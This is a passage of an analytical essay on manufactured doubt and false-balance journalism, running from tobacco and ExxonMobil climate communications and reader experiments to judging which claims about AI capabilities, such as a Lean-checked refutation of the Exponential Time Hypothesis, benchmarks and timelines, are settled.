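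ExxonMobil answers that it never suppressed its research, and points to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company contributed to the science, but object that its research and its advertorials reached different audiences. The company's typical peer-reviewed paper had 21 citations, while the advertorials, which cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars, appeared in a newspaper with millions of readers.

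Swarup (2020), a company vice president, made a sharper objection in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and Swarup argued that the study had used Mobil's advertisements to accuse Exxon of inconsistency. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reports that Swarup also said the activist group Greenpeace had cherry-picked the advertorials, and that Swarup cited a critical review of the study's method that Exxon had commissioned.

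Swarup was right that the separation between Exxon and Mobil mattered. The internal documents were almost all Exxon's, while Mobil had bought the climate advertorials that appeared before the merger, so a contradiction between the two didn't make either company a hypocrite. The 2017 study even set an Exxon plan from 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" beside the first advertorial of 1989, which was Mobil's.

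In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched a larger set of 1,448 advertisements. They found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, of which 28 (72%) expressed doubt. From 2000 to 2004, when a single company was responsible for all the advertisements, 12 of 16 expressed doubt. They also found that Mobil had paid for climate research at Columbia University. A 1995 industry primer with a Mobil coauthor described the contrarian arguments as unconvincing, two years before Mobil's Kyoto advertisement. This evidence is a stronger response to Swarup's objection than the original study was.

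In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) also treated the criticism as an example of manufactured doubt. Their complaint about disclosure was reasonable, since Swarup wrote that ExxonMobil had requested the review but did not say that the company had paid for it. Still, Swarup's objection led to better evidence.

### Exxon's forecasts

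In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents that company scientists wrote between 1977 and 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that these scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic partners.

The study fitted one straight line to each projection and another to the temperatures that followed, generally up to 2019. A projection passed if the two trends differed by no more than the margin of error. Ten of the 16 passed, two predicted too much warming, and four predicted too little.

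That test can fail a good climate model because someone guessed future emissions wrongly. A second test therefore compares warming with radiative forcing, the extra heating from greenhouse gases, in watts per square meter. If the concentration of carbon dioxide rises from *p* to *p*′, the forcing is

Δ*F* = 5.35 × ln(*p*′/*p*)

Doubling the carbon dioxide concentration produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. Multiplying a projection's warming per unit of forcing by 3.7 gives the warming it implies for doubled carbon dioxide, whatever emissions it was based on. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test. The low end of the study's headline range, 63%, is 10 of 16 projections, counting each emissions scenario separately. The high end, 83%, is 10 of 12, counting each graph or table once.

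The company's projections showed average warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections. The paper also gives skill scores, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and anything below zero is worse than predicting no change. The company's 16 projections averaged 67%, and the independent ones averaged 69%.

The error ranges on Exxon's projections are better evidence of what its managers could have known at the time than the projections' later accuracy. The average projection had an uncertainty of about 21%, close to the 16% in academic work, and the range excluded zero warming, so the scientists were unsure only about how much the world would warm. Their middle estimate for when the human effect would become detectable was 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced a detectable effect in 1995. Yet in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee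 Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or on "sheer speculation". In 2004 ExxonMobil was still telling the public that uncertainties limited "objective, quantitative determinations regarding the human role".

ExxonMobil spokesman Todd Spitler told Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023, *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*) that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. He said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the company had not addressed the specifics of the study. Spitler's account of how the company's understanding developed fits the projections well, but doesn't explain why Raymond called such models speculation.

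In 2019 ExxonMobil defeated a New York lawsuit that accused it of misleading people over climate change, as *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* mentions. The case concerned what the company told investors about the future costs of climate rules, so the verdict did not decide whether the advertorials had misled newspaper readers.

### Giving reporters a second side

A reporter who follows the balance norm needs someone to quote against a new cancer study, often by the same evening. The tobacco committee could offer a distinguished scientist and a booklet. Oreskes and Conway recount that industry representatives also met senior editors and asked for balanced coverage.

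Doubt suited this purpose better than denial because scientists didn't have to defend a claim that cigarettes were safe. They needed only credentials and a way to contact reporters to say that the question was still open.

*Merchants of Doubt* follows several physicists from one dispute to the next. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute research grants and later disputed the evidence on global warming. S. Fred Singer challenged the science on the ozone layer, second-hand smoke and the climate. Oreskes and Conway argue that these men persisted more out of hostility to government regulation than for money. If so, companies could find people who already disagreed and help them reach a larger audience, without having to make anyone lie.

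In a 1993 advertorial titled "Apocalypse no", Mobil quoted the climate contrarian Robert Balling and Singer's view that a modest warming "may well be beneficial". In 2001 ExxonMobil gave reporters a set of "climate talking points" that questioned the IPCC's authority. According to Supran and Oreskes, since at least the late 1980s Exxon had also funded outside groups and individuals who cast doubt on climate science.

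The number of news stories this produced is harder to establish. The skeptical scientists whom industry groups promoted around 1990 would probably have reached some reporters without that help, and the advertorials reached readers without going through reporters.

Tobacco companies later sought the same standing with expert committees. When the US Institute of Medicine studied supposedly less harmful tobacco products, Philip Morris argued that the committee should hear from all stakeholders. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts*, the committee's invitation to the companies framed the "health establishment" and the industry as two legitimate positions in need of a mediator.

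### How historians established intent

Historians need private records to tell whether a company sincerely doubted a finding, because its advertisements may look the same either way. The tobacco industry's records began to emerge in the 1990s. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, stole a set of documents, and copies reached Congress. According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of studies based on the papers Glantz received, others from Congress, and the files of a former officer of British American Tobacco.

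A leaker chooses what to copy, so leaked documents can make a company look worse than its full files would. Lawsuits later forced the tobacco industry to release more than 47 million pages, which let historians check whether a memo was typical and whether anyone acted on it. The University of California, San Francisco keeps a searchable archive of these pages.

The record for ExxonMobil is much smaller. Supran and Oreskes had 32 internal documents, most of which journalists had obtained. The company complained of "deliberately cherry-picked statements". In response, they coded every document, including those ExxonMobil had published in its defense. Their sample doesn't show what the unpublished files contain.

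### A four-part test

The two cases suggest four kinds of evidence that doubt is manufactured. Each helps to rule out a more innocent explanation:

1. **Private knowledge contrary to public claims.** This rules out an honest mistake.
2. **Funding of the doubt.** This connects the doubt to an interest, and separates a campaign from dissent that a company merely welcomes.
3. **Concealment of that funding.** This separates a campaign from open advocacy, which the audience can discount.
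4. **Benefit from delay.** This explains why someone would pay for doubt without expecting to win the argument.

The dispute over Exxon and Mobil shows that the test for private knowledge must be strict. The private knowledge and the public statement must come from the same organization and concern the same question. Brown & Williamson meets this test on addiction. Its general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

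Both industries funded efforts to create doubt, but they also funded some real research, so their choice of projects is informative. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined the part that industry lawyers, as well as scientists, played in choosing what to fund.

Concealment is the least consistent of the four features. The cigarette companies signed the "Frank Statement", and Mobil and ExxonMobil put their names on the advertorials. But *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* traces two such reports, from 1983 and 1986, to the company. The academic J. J. Boddewyn did not disclose ties to the tobacco industry in either one. He also agreed to testify to a New Zealand parliamentary committee for $10,000 plus travel. The studies of ExxonMobil's documents give much better evidence of the other three features than of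 concealment. Openness about money counts in a company's favor, but a signed advertisement can still mislead.

Delay was valuable to both industries. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris used a "sand in the gears" strategy to delay a US government assessment of second-hand smoke for two and a half years. Mobil warned in a 1983 report on the greenhouse effect that national concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels.

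The test applies to a campaign's sponsor, not to the scientists it funds. It also takes too long to meet de Melo-Martín's demand for a test that works before the damage occurs. The tobacco papers came out four decades after the Plaza Hotel meeting, and news reports about Exxon's first warnings appeared nearly four decades after the warnings themselves. In a current dispute, including one about AI, reporters can often find out who pays and who gains from delay, but honest doubters may have sponsors and interests too. Reporters usually can't establish what a company privately knew without internal documents or a witness.

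## What readers conclude from two opposed experts

Experiments can isolate the effect of a balanced story because researchers randomly assign people to read different versions. Most experiments on films, economics, vaccines and climate change have found that presenting two opposed experts leads readers to underestimate how much experts agree. The effect on readers' own beliefs about the subject is less consistent.

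### Film critics and economists

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told every participant how many experts on a panel held each opinion. Some participants also read one comment from each side. The count already included the two commenters, so their comments added no information about how far the panel agreed.

In three of the four studies, the experts were film critics. Koehler chose ten films from Metacritic, a website that converts reviews into scores from 0 to 100 and combines them. Critics had largely praised five of the films and had mixed opinions of the other five. Participants saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed and negative, but not its title, and estimated its overall Metacritic score. One group also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, labeled as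 the extremes.

Koehler measured how far apart each person placed the good and the mediocre films, relative to the spread of that person's ratings. In all three studies, people who read the opposed excerpts separated the films less sharply than people who saw only the count. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations in a study of 184 people, 0.35 in one of 275, and 0.59 in one of 281. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In the study with the largest effect, participants had to rate each excerpt before they rated the film, which forced them to pay attention to the excerpt. Koehler suggests that balance might therefore do more harm in a newspaper, where a quote may draw more attention than a background sentence about what most experts think.

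The loss looks smaller when measured in rating points. In the study of 184 people, those who saw only the count gave the good films an average of 90.0 and the mediocre ones 54.6. Those who also read the excerpts gave them 88.4 and 54.1, so both groups must have relied mainly on the count. However, Koehler had excluded people whose ratings barely distinguished the good films from the mediocre ones, which may have removed some of the people whom the excerpts confused most.

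At the end of the third film study, participants rated how much the critics had generally agreed. The excerpts lowered the average rating by more than one standard deviation. Some of this drop may not have been an error, because these participants had just read ten pairs of conflicting reviews and the question was about the reviews they had seen.

The fourth study used a University of Chicago panel of leading economists. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements and the panel's answers to it. The last column below shows how likely two randomly chosen panelists are to give the same answer. For the carbon tax statement, the probability is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%.

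| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed | Two panelists give the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason why US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

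Some participants also read two comments, one from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed. All participants then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two panelists would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. On a combined measure, people who read the comments saw less difference between the high-agreement and low-agreement issues, mainly because they underrated agreement where it was high. This effect accounted for about 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. It was clear in the ratings of agreement and present in the two-panelist estimates, but not statistically significant in the predictions about 20 further economists. The comments seem to have distorted participants' general impression of agreement more than their ability to use the count.

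Koehler also asked whether the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Again, people who read the comments distinguished less clearly between the two kinds of issue. The average answer on a five-point scale was also higher when the supporter's comment came first (3.25) than when the opponent's did (2.87).

### Why redundant comments might matter

Koehler proposed four explanations, and more than one may be right:

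- People may fail to allow for how someone chose a comment. In a 1980 experiment, people saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard and generalized from him to other guards, even if they knew that he was unusually cruel.
- Two opposed comments may make people picture two camps. People tend to spread their estimates evenly across the categories they have in mind, which would pull them toward 50%.
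- Conflict may cause a general feeling of uncertainty. People who see the arguments from both sides of a legal case can be less confident in their predictions than people who see one side, even when their predictions are more accurate.
- People may think that the two comments cancel out but still let them dilute the useful information in the count.

Koehler considered dilution less likely than the other explanations, but the evidence against it is weak. In two of the film studies, a third group read two moderate excerpts that didn't conflict. These did not reduce discrimination in the same way as the opposed excerpts, but the group's results fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

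### Mistaking two quotes for a sample

Suppose a reader is unsure what share of experts supports a claim. Statisticians often represent such uncertainty with a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The larger *a* and *b* are, the more firmly the reader holds the view. If the reader ignores how the reporter chose the quotes and treats each one as a random draw from all the experts, a supporting quote adds 1 to *a* and an opposing quote adds 1 to *b*.

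A reader with no prior view starts at Beta(1, 1), which makes every share equally likely and has an average of 50%. After a story with one quote on each side, the reader is at Beta(2, 2), which also averages 50%. A reader who starts at 90% with Beta(9, 1) moves to Beta(10, 2) and falls to 10/12, or 83%. More such stories move the reader further:

| Starting view | Average at the start | After one balanced story | After ten |
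|---|---|---|---|
| No prior view, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weakly held support, Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 83% | 63% |
| Firmly held support, Beta(90, 10) | 90% | 89% | 83% |
| Weakly held doubt, Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 17% | 37% |

Two opposed quotes would be evidence that experts are divided if the reporter had called two experts at random. If 90% of experts supported the claim, two random calls would produce one quote on each side only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 50% of the time if experts were evenly split. But reporters don't choose experts at random, and a reporter who looks for an opponent can find one in either case. A reader who starts at 90% and knows that the reporter picked the quotes to oppose each other should stay at 90%.

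Balanced coverage can also promote hype. If nine in ten specialists reject a company's claim about its product, a story that gives the company and its critics equal space makes the claim look better supported than it is.

Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, studied the same mistake in a computer model. Their simulated readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but treat the events in the news as a representative sample of what happens. One kind of simulated journalist reports equal amounts of evidence for two sides, even when most of the evidence supports one of them. Readers can then form inaccurate beliefs even though every report is true. If they also tend to reject evidence against their existing views, equal reporting can drive them further apart. The model assumes that readers overlook how journalists select evidence, so it can't measure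 how many real readers do.

Counting the two commenters twice probably doesn't explain all of Koehler's results. If 93 of 100 economists support a carbon tax and two oppose it, support among those with a definite view is 97.9%. Counting the commenters, one from each side, a second time would lower this only to 96.9%. Such a small change fits the weak effect on predictions about 20 further economists, but it could hardly explain the clearer effect on ratings of agreement. A feeling of conflict may have contributed to that second effect.

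### Vaccines and climate change

Outside Koehler's studies, readers usually have no count of the experts on each side to correct their impression. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of news article: one with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only claims against it, one with only claims for it, and one on an unrelated topic. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines did not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

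Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested a balanced article about climate change on 714 Americans. It first presented scientists whose research supported human-caused warming, and then scientists who rejected this and offered other explanations. Some participants first read that 97% of climate scientists agreed, or a warning that explained how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to confuse the public. Some read both. Everyone then estimated the share of scientists who agreed that humans were causing warming:

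| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| Balanced article | 63.5% |
| Warning, then balanced article | 70.0% |
| Statement of the 97% consensus, then balanced article | 86.1% |
| Statement and warning, then balanced article | 83.9% |

The balanced article lowered the estimate by 5.4 percentage points, a difference that was barely statistically significant. People who read nothing already underestimated the true figure by about 28 points, so the article added relatively little to a large existing error. It had no significant effect on participants' own acceptance of climate change, their trust in climate scientists or their support for climate policies.

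Cook and colleagues compared the balanced article with no article at all, so the drop might have come from the contrarians' arguments rather than from the equal space they received. Dixon and Clarke's design is better on this point because it includes one-sided articles.

Other experiments on climate change also found harm from balanced coverage. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* describes three experiments by Megan Imundo and David Rapp in which people who saw both sides gave lower estimates of scientific agreement. Cook and colleagues cite a study by McCright and others in which balanced articles did reduce acceptance of climate change and support for cutting emissions. In that study, misinformation affected conservatives most and had no effect on liberals.

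Koehler reviews two older studies with mixed results. In 2004, Corbett and Durfee gave people newspaper stories about a scientific finding. Mentioning other studies with opposite results changed how certain the science seemed, but a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect. In 2012, Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of articles that either agreed or disagreed. Disagreement increased uncertainty about one issue and decreased it about another. Two opposed experts therefore don't always make readers less certain, and researchers can't yet predict well when they will.

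### Who the dissenter is

Readers might protect themselves by checking whether the dissenter knows the subject or has something to gain. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues tested this in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025) with 105 Australian psychology students, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 other Australians.

Each participant read 16 news items of about 50 words. The items reported real findings from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, such as that moonlit nights cause northern black swifts to fly to great heights. Each item ended with another expert calling the findings debatable. The researchers varied whether this expert worked in the relevant field and whether they had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills or a commitment to a rival theory.

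In all three groups, dissent from someone in the relevant field did more damage. Average belief in the finding, on a scale from 0 to 10, was:

| Group | Dissenter in the relevant field | Dissenter from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.54 | 6.19 |
| International group | 5.94 | 6.24 |
| Other Australians | 6.37 | 6.83 |

The dissenter's vested interests mattered less. The students believed the finding more if the dissenter had a vested interest (6.06, compared with 5.67), but the other two groups showed no significant difference. The last group also rated the dissenter's trustworthiness, giving 3.96 out of 10 to dissenters with an interest and 4.95 to those without one. They noticed the interest and trusted the person less, but this did not significantly restore their belief in the disputed finding.

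If this result holds more widely, disclosing who pays a critic may do little to protect readers from manufactured doubt. A company could openly sponsor a well-qualified critic and still lower readers' belief in a sound finding. But the groups were small, and the dissenter's financial interest appeared only in the job description. Readers might react differently to a report stating that the critic's employer would lose sales if the finding were true. Every item in the experiments also included a dissenter, so the results do not measure how much the disagreement itself lowered belief.

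### Saying where the evidence lies

One remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, which includes the dissenter but also states where most experts stand. The BBC adopted it after a 2011 review for the BBC Trust, then its governing body, suggested that some of its science coverage suffered from false balance. The BBC began offering workshops to make reporters aware of the problem. In 2014 the Trust stressed that it was important to try to establish where the weight of scientific agreement lies and to make this clear to audiences. The US broadcaster NPR had a similar rule in its 2012 ethics handbook.

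Weight-of-evidence reporting, which tells readers where most experts stand, seems to partly correct false balance. In *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), Koehler, of the University of Waterloo, calls it "an imperfect remedy" because opposed comments affected people even when they had an exact count of expert opinions. But everyone in Koehler's studies saw the count, so the studies can't show how much it helped. Earlier research Koehler cites found that such information reduces the harm from balanced stories, and Imundo and Rapp found that emphasizing the expert consensus reduced the weight participants gave to climate deniers.

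Presentation may also matter. In a 2015 experiment by Dixon and others, telling readers what share of scientists rejected the link between vaccines and autism did more to offset a balanced story's effect on their beliefs when a photograph of one or more of those scientists accompanied the information.

In Cook and colleagues' experiment, participants who read the 97% statement gave the most accurate estimates of agreement, but they could answer partly from memory because they had just seen the figure. Their own acceptance of climate change rose much less, from 3.25 to 3.52 on a five-point scale, and this effect was not quite statistically significant.

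A similar gap appears in a dispute over a well-known 2015 study of consensus messages about climate change. The study reported that such a message increased people's key beliefs about climate change and, through these, their support for action. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) reanalyzed the data and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from a control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Telling people what experts think corrects their mistakes about expert opinion but may not change their own views on the subject.

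### Adding more guests or warning viewers

A broadcaster might try to show the weight of evidence by inviting more people from the majority side. Schmid and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 887 people, mostly students at German universities. Participants learned about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television debate. The panel had either three vaccine supporters and three deniers, or five supporters and one denier. In some versions a supporter answered the denier, and in others the supporters stayed silent.

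Watching the debate made people less favorable to the vaccine and less willing to get it. The researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the deniers reduced this damage. In the first experiment, with 101 participants, there was a hint that a larger majority helped if a supporter answered the denier, but this did not recur in the second, with 390. In the third, with 396, every guest spoke, and outnumbering the deniers still made no significant difference. More than 80% of participants in that experiment correctly remembered how many people were on each side, so they had not simply overlooked the numbers.

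Koehler suggests that two opposing comments make people picture two equal camps. If that were the main problem, showing five guests against one should have helped. But Schmid and colleagues measured attitudes to a vaccine, not estimates of expert agreement, and five to one is still far from the 97% consensus on climate change.

The second and third experiments also tested a written warning that explained false balance and said the debate might contain it. In both, the warning reduced the damage to people's confidence in the vaccine and their intention to get it, but it significantly protected their general attitudes only in the second experiment. The warning's effects were small. A reply from a supporter of the vaccine accounted for two to seven times as much of the remaining variation in intentions as the warning did. Still, an editor can show the same warning before many programs, and it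 helped even when nobody answered the denier.

Cook and colleagues' warning about the tobacco industry also worked, bringing estimates of agreement back to about the level given by people who had read nothing. A second experiment, with 392 people, used a climate petition with more than 31,000 signatures, over 99% of which came from people with no expertise in climate science. The petition made strong supporters of free markets less accepting of climate change. It did not have this effect on people who had first read about an old cigarette advertisement that cited the approval of 20,679 physicians. Readers could apparently learn about the technique from one case and recognize it in another.

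In all these experiments, the dissenters were wrong. None of the experiments tested whether a warning also leads people to dismiss a dissenter who is right, or to overlook a real split among experts. Either effect would matter a great deal for a subject on which experts often disagree for good reasons.

### How far the results apply to AI

Few experiments vary expert agreement about AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two. Messages about scientific consensus increased perceived agreement among scientists, which was linked to more favorable beliefs and more hope, and through these to more support for AI research. Like those in the disputed climate study, these effects were indirect, so they do not establish that the messages increased support overall. The experiments were also about support for beneficial AI, not beliefs about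 what AI can do. If the effect is real, companies could use claims of expert agreement to promote hype.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) studied how news about AI affected trust among 1,491 Americans, but did not vary how much experts agreed. Surveys of what people believe about AI can't show how expert disagreement affects readers either, because they don't control what respondents have read.

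Koehler's results probably carry over best to reporting on AI. They were similar for subjects as different as films and economics, and most participants had no strong opinions to defend. Many readers also have no strong opinion when they see a technical claim about a new model. Koehler was less sure about unfamiliar subjects, where readers might rely more on credentials and dismiss a small minority of experts, or might be even quicker to conclude from a disagreement that no consensus exists. The news items that van Antwerpen and colleagues used also resemble reports of AI test results, since each gave one finding on a politically neutral subject and one skeptical comment.

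The results on climate change and vaccines are a weaker guide to how readers respond to stories about AI. People had heard about both subjects for years, and their politics affected how they responded to stories about climate change. With AI, readers can also try a chatbot themselves, which could protect them from a misleading quote, or mislead them further if they try an old model.

The remedies are harder to apply to AI reporting because they depend on knowing the weight of evidence. A figure such as 97% can remain accurate for years in climate science, but a count of expert opinion about what AI can do may be out of date within months. For many capability claims, the best evidence is test results rather than a count of experts. These experiments on readers do not show whether a sentence about test results corrects misperceptions as well as "97% of scientists agree" does.

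The source of the message may matter too. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that a message about consensus also changes how people see the scientists. Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, according to *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, so a statement that AI researchers agree might persuade fewer people than a similar statement about climate scientists.

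The story about the AI model that completed 83 of 100 tax returns could be used as a direct test. Researchers could tell every participant how the model and human accountants had scored, and show half of them the founder's and the professor's comments as well. Participants would then estimate how many of the next 100 returns the model would complete correctly, and researchers could compare those estimates with its actual score. Another version would need outside testers whose results really conflicted, to find out whether a warning about false balance makes readers ignore disagreement they should take seriously.

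## Which claims about AI are settled and which are disputed

Boykoff and Boykoff could judge climate stories against IPCC reports. AI has no equally good standard, partly because the subject ranges from theorems to the future of the economy, so reporters have to weigh the evidence for each claim separately. Mathematics is the easiest place to start because a computer can check a proof.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

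In computer science, the 3-SAT problem asks whether a row of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on". With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings, about a million for 20 switches and a trillion for 40. Some algorithms avoid trying them all, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on how fast any algorithm for 3-SAT can be. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that there is some fixed number *c* above zero such that every such algorithm needs time at least 2ᶜⁿ.

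On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the hypothesis is false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI's algorithm runs in roughly 2ʳⁿ time, where *r* is proportional to log log *n* / √(log *n*). As *n* grows, *r* shrinks toward zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed positive *c*.

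It shrinks extremely slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, and taking the unspecified constant of proportionality to be 1, the values are:

| Number of switches, *n* | Value of *r* |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1 |
| 2^64 (20 digits long) | 0.75 |
| 2^256 (78 digits long) | 0.5 |
| 2^1024 (309 digits long) | 0.31 |

When *r* is 1, the formula guarantees no improvement over trying every setting. The refutation is a major theoretical result, but it therefore doesn't by itself make software faster. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assumed the hypothesis or a stronger one. Their conclusions have lost that support but may still be true.

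### What a computer-checked proof certifies

Both companies also published their proofs in Lean. Lean checks the proof of the theorem as stated in the Lean file, which may differ from the theorem in the paper.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes two such mismatches. OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. The exponent still shrinks relative to *n*, so the slower algorithm also refutes the hypothesis. Both companies' Lean files measure time on a theoretical machine, while the papers use a model of an ordinary computer. On November 6, independent researcher Carlos Toledo reported further checks that connected the two models.

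The article's headline is easy to misread. Lean checked the steps of Anthropic's proof, and copies of the AI compared the theorem as stated in Lean with the printed version.

A committee of physicists examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists mathematically. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish the theory's existence. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. A reporter seeking a second opinion on a computer-checked proof should therefore call someone who has read the formal statement.

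The Exponential Time Hypothesis now also has disproofs that people can follow more easily. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted *An elementary refutation of ETH*, an 18-page proof that they call "elementary and self-contained" (Cook, 2026). Impagliazzo, one of three academics organizing a review for OpenAI, told *Science* that the result was "not 100% certain". A story that set this remark against OpenAI's announcement but left out the Lean proofs would make a proved theorem look disputed.

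Lean also can't verify how a proof was found. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal model found the core algorithm with "no human input" and that researchers then helped improve the presentation. The evidence for this is the company's own record of the work. An outside expert could accept the theorem and still reasonably ask about that record.

Reporters who had relied on expert opinion about the hypothesis would have been wrong. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions of this kind, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. That prediction held for ten years. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published an old note on why experts believed several similar conjectures.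 One reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, which Gasarch called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". The consensus on climate change rests on measurements, so it deserves a different amount of trust. Reporting on what most experts think is more useful if it also gives their reasons.

One theorem shows what AI can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI announced solutions to 377 open mathematical questions in October 2026 after trying roughly 4,000, so the model solved fewer than one in ten. It is settled that AI can solve problems that defeated mathematicians, and also that it fails at most of the open problems people give it.

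### Test scores and paid work

A benchmark score shows what share of a set of tasks a model got right under particular conditions. If the test is sound, that result is as settled as any other measurement. But people tend to want to know something the score doesn't establish, such as whether the model could do somebody's job.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress using a measure called the "time horizon". A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April.

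A three-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do three hours of anyone's work. If a project requires five such tasks to be done correctly, and the model has an 80% chance of success on each, it completes the project about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), assuming that failures are independent and nobody corrects them. A person who checks each step could raise that a lot, but the time saved would then depend on how long the checking takes. The test tasks are also clearly specified, while much paid work consists of finding out what the client wants.

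Tests built from real jobs come closer. On one of them, the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its best model matched professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects, though someone still has to identify which projects those are.

Scores can also make AI look weaker than it is. Todd notes that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. A reporter who dismissed the first rise as trivial would be surprised by the scores that followed. Todd also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was already 94% by September 2026. Todd had also suspected a large gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. That gap closed quickly in mathematics,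 but it may be wider in jobs where answers are harder to check.

### When broader abilities will arrive

Forecasters disagree about when AI will surpass people at desk work. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, reports their forecasts of when AI will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

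In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive sooner, in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

The case for expecting faster progress rests on AI speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of AI causing such a speedup by November 2026. If better models help build still better ones, progress will be faster than the trend from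 earlier years predicts.

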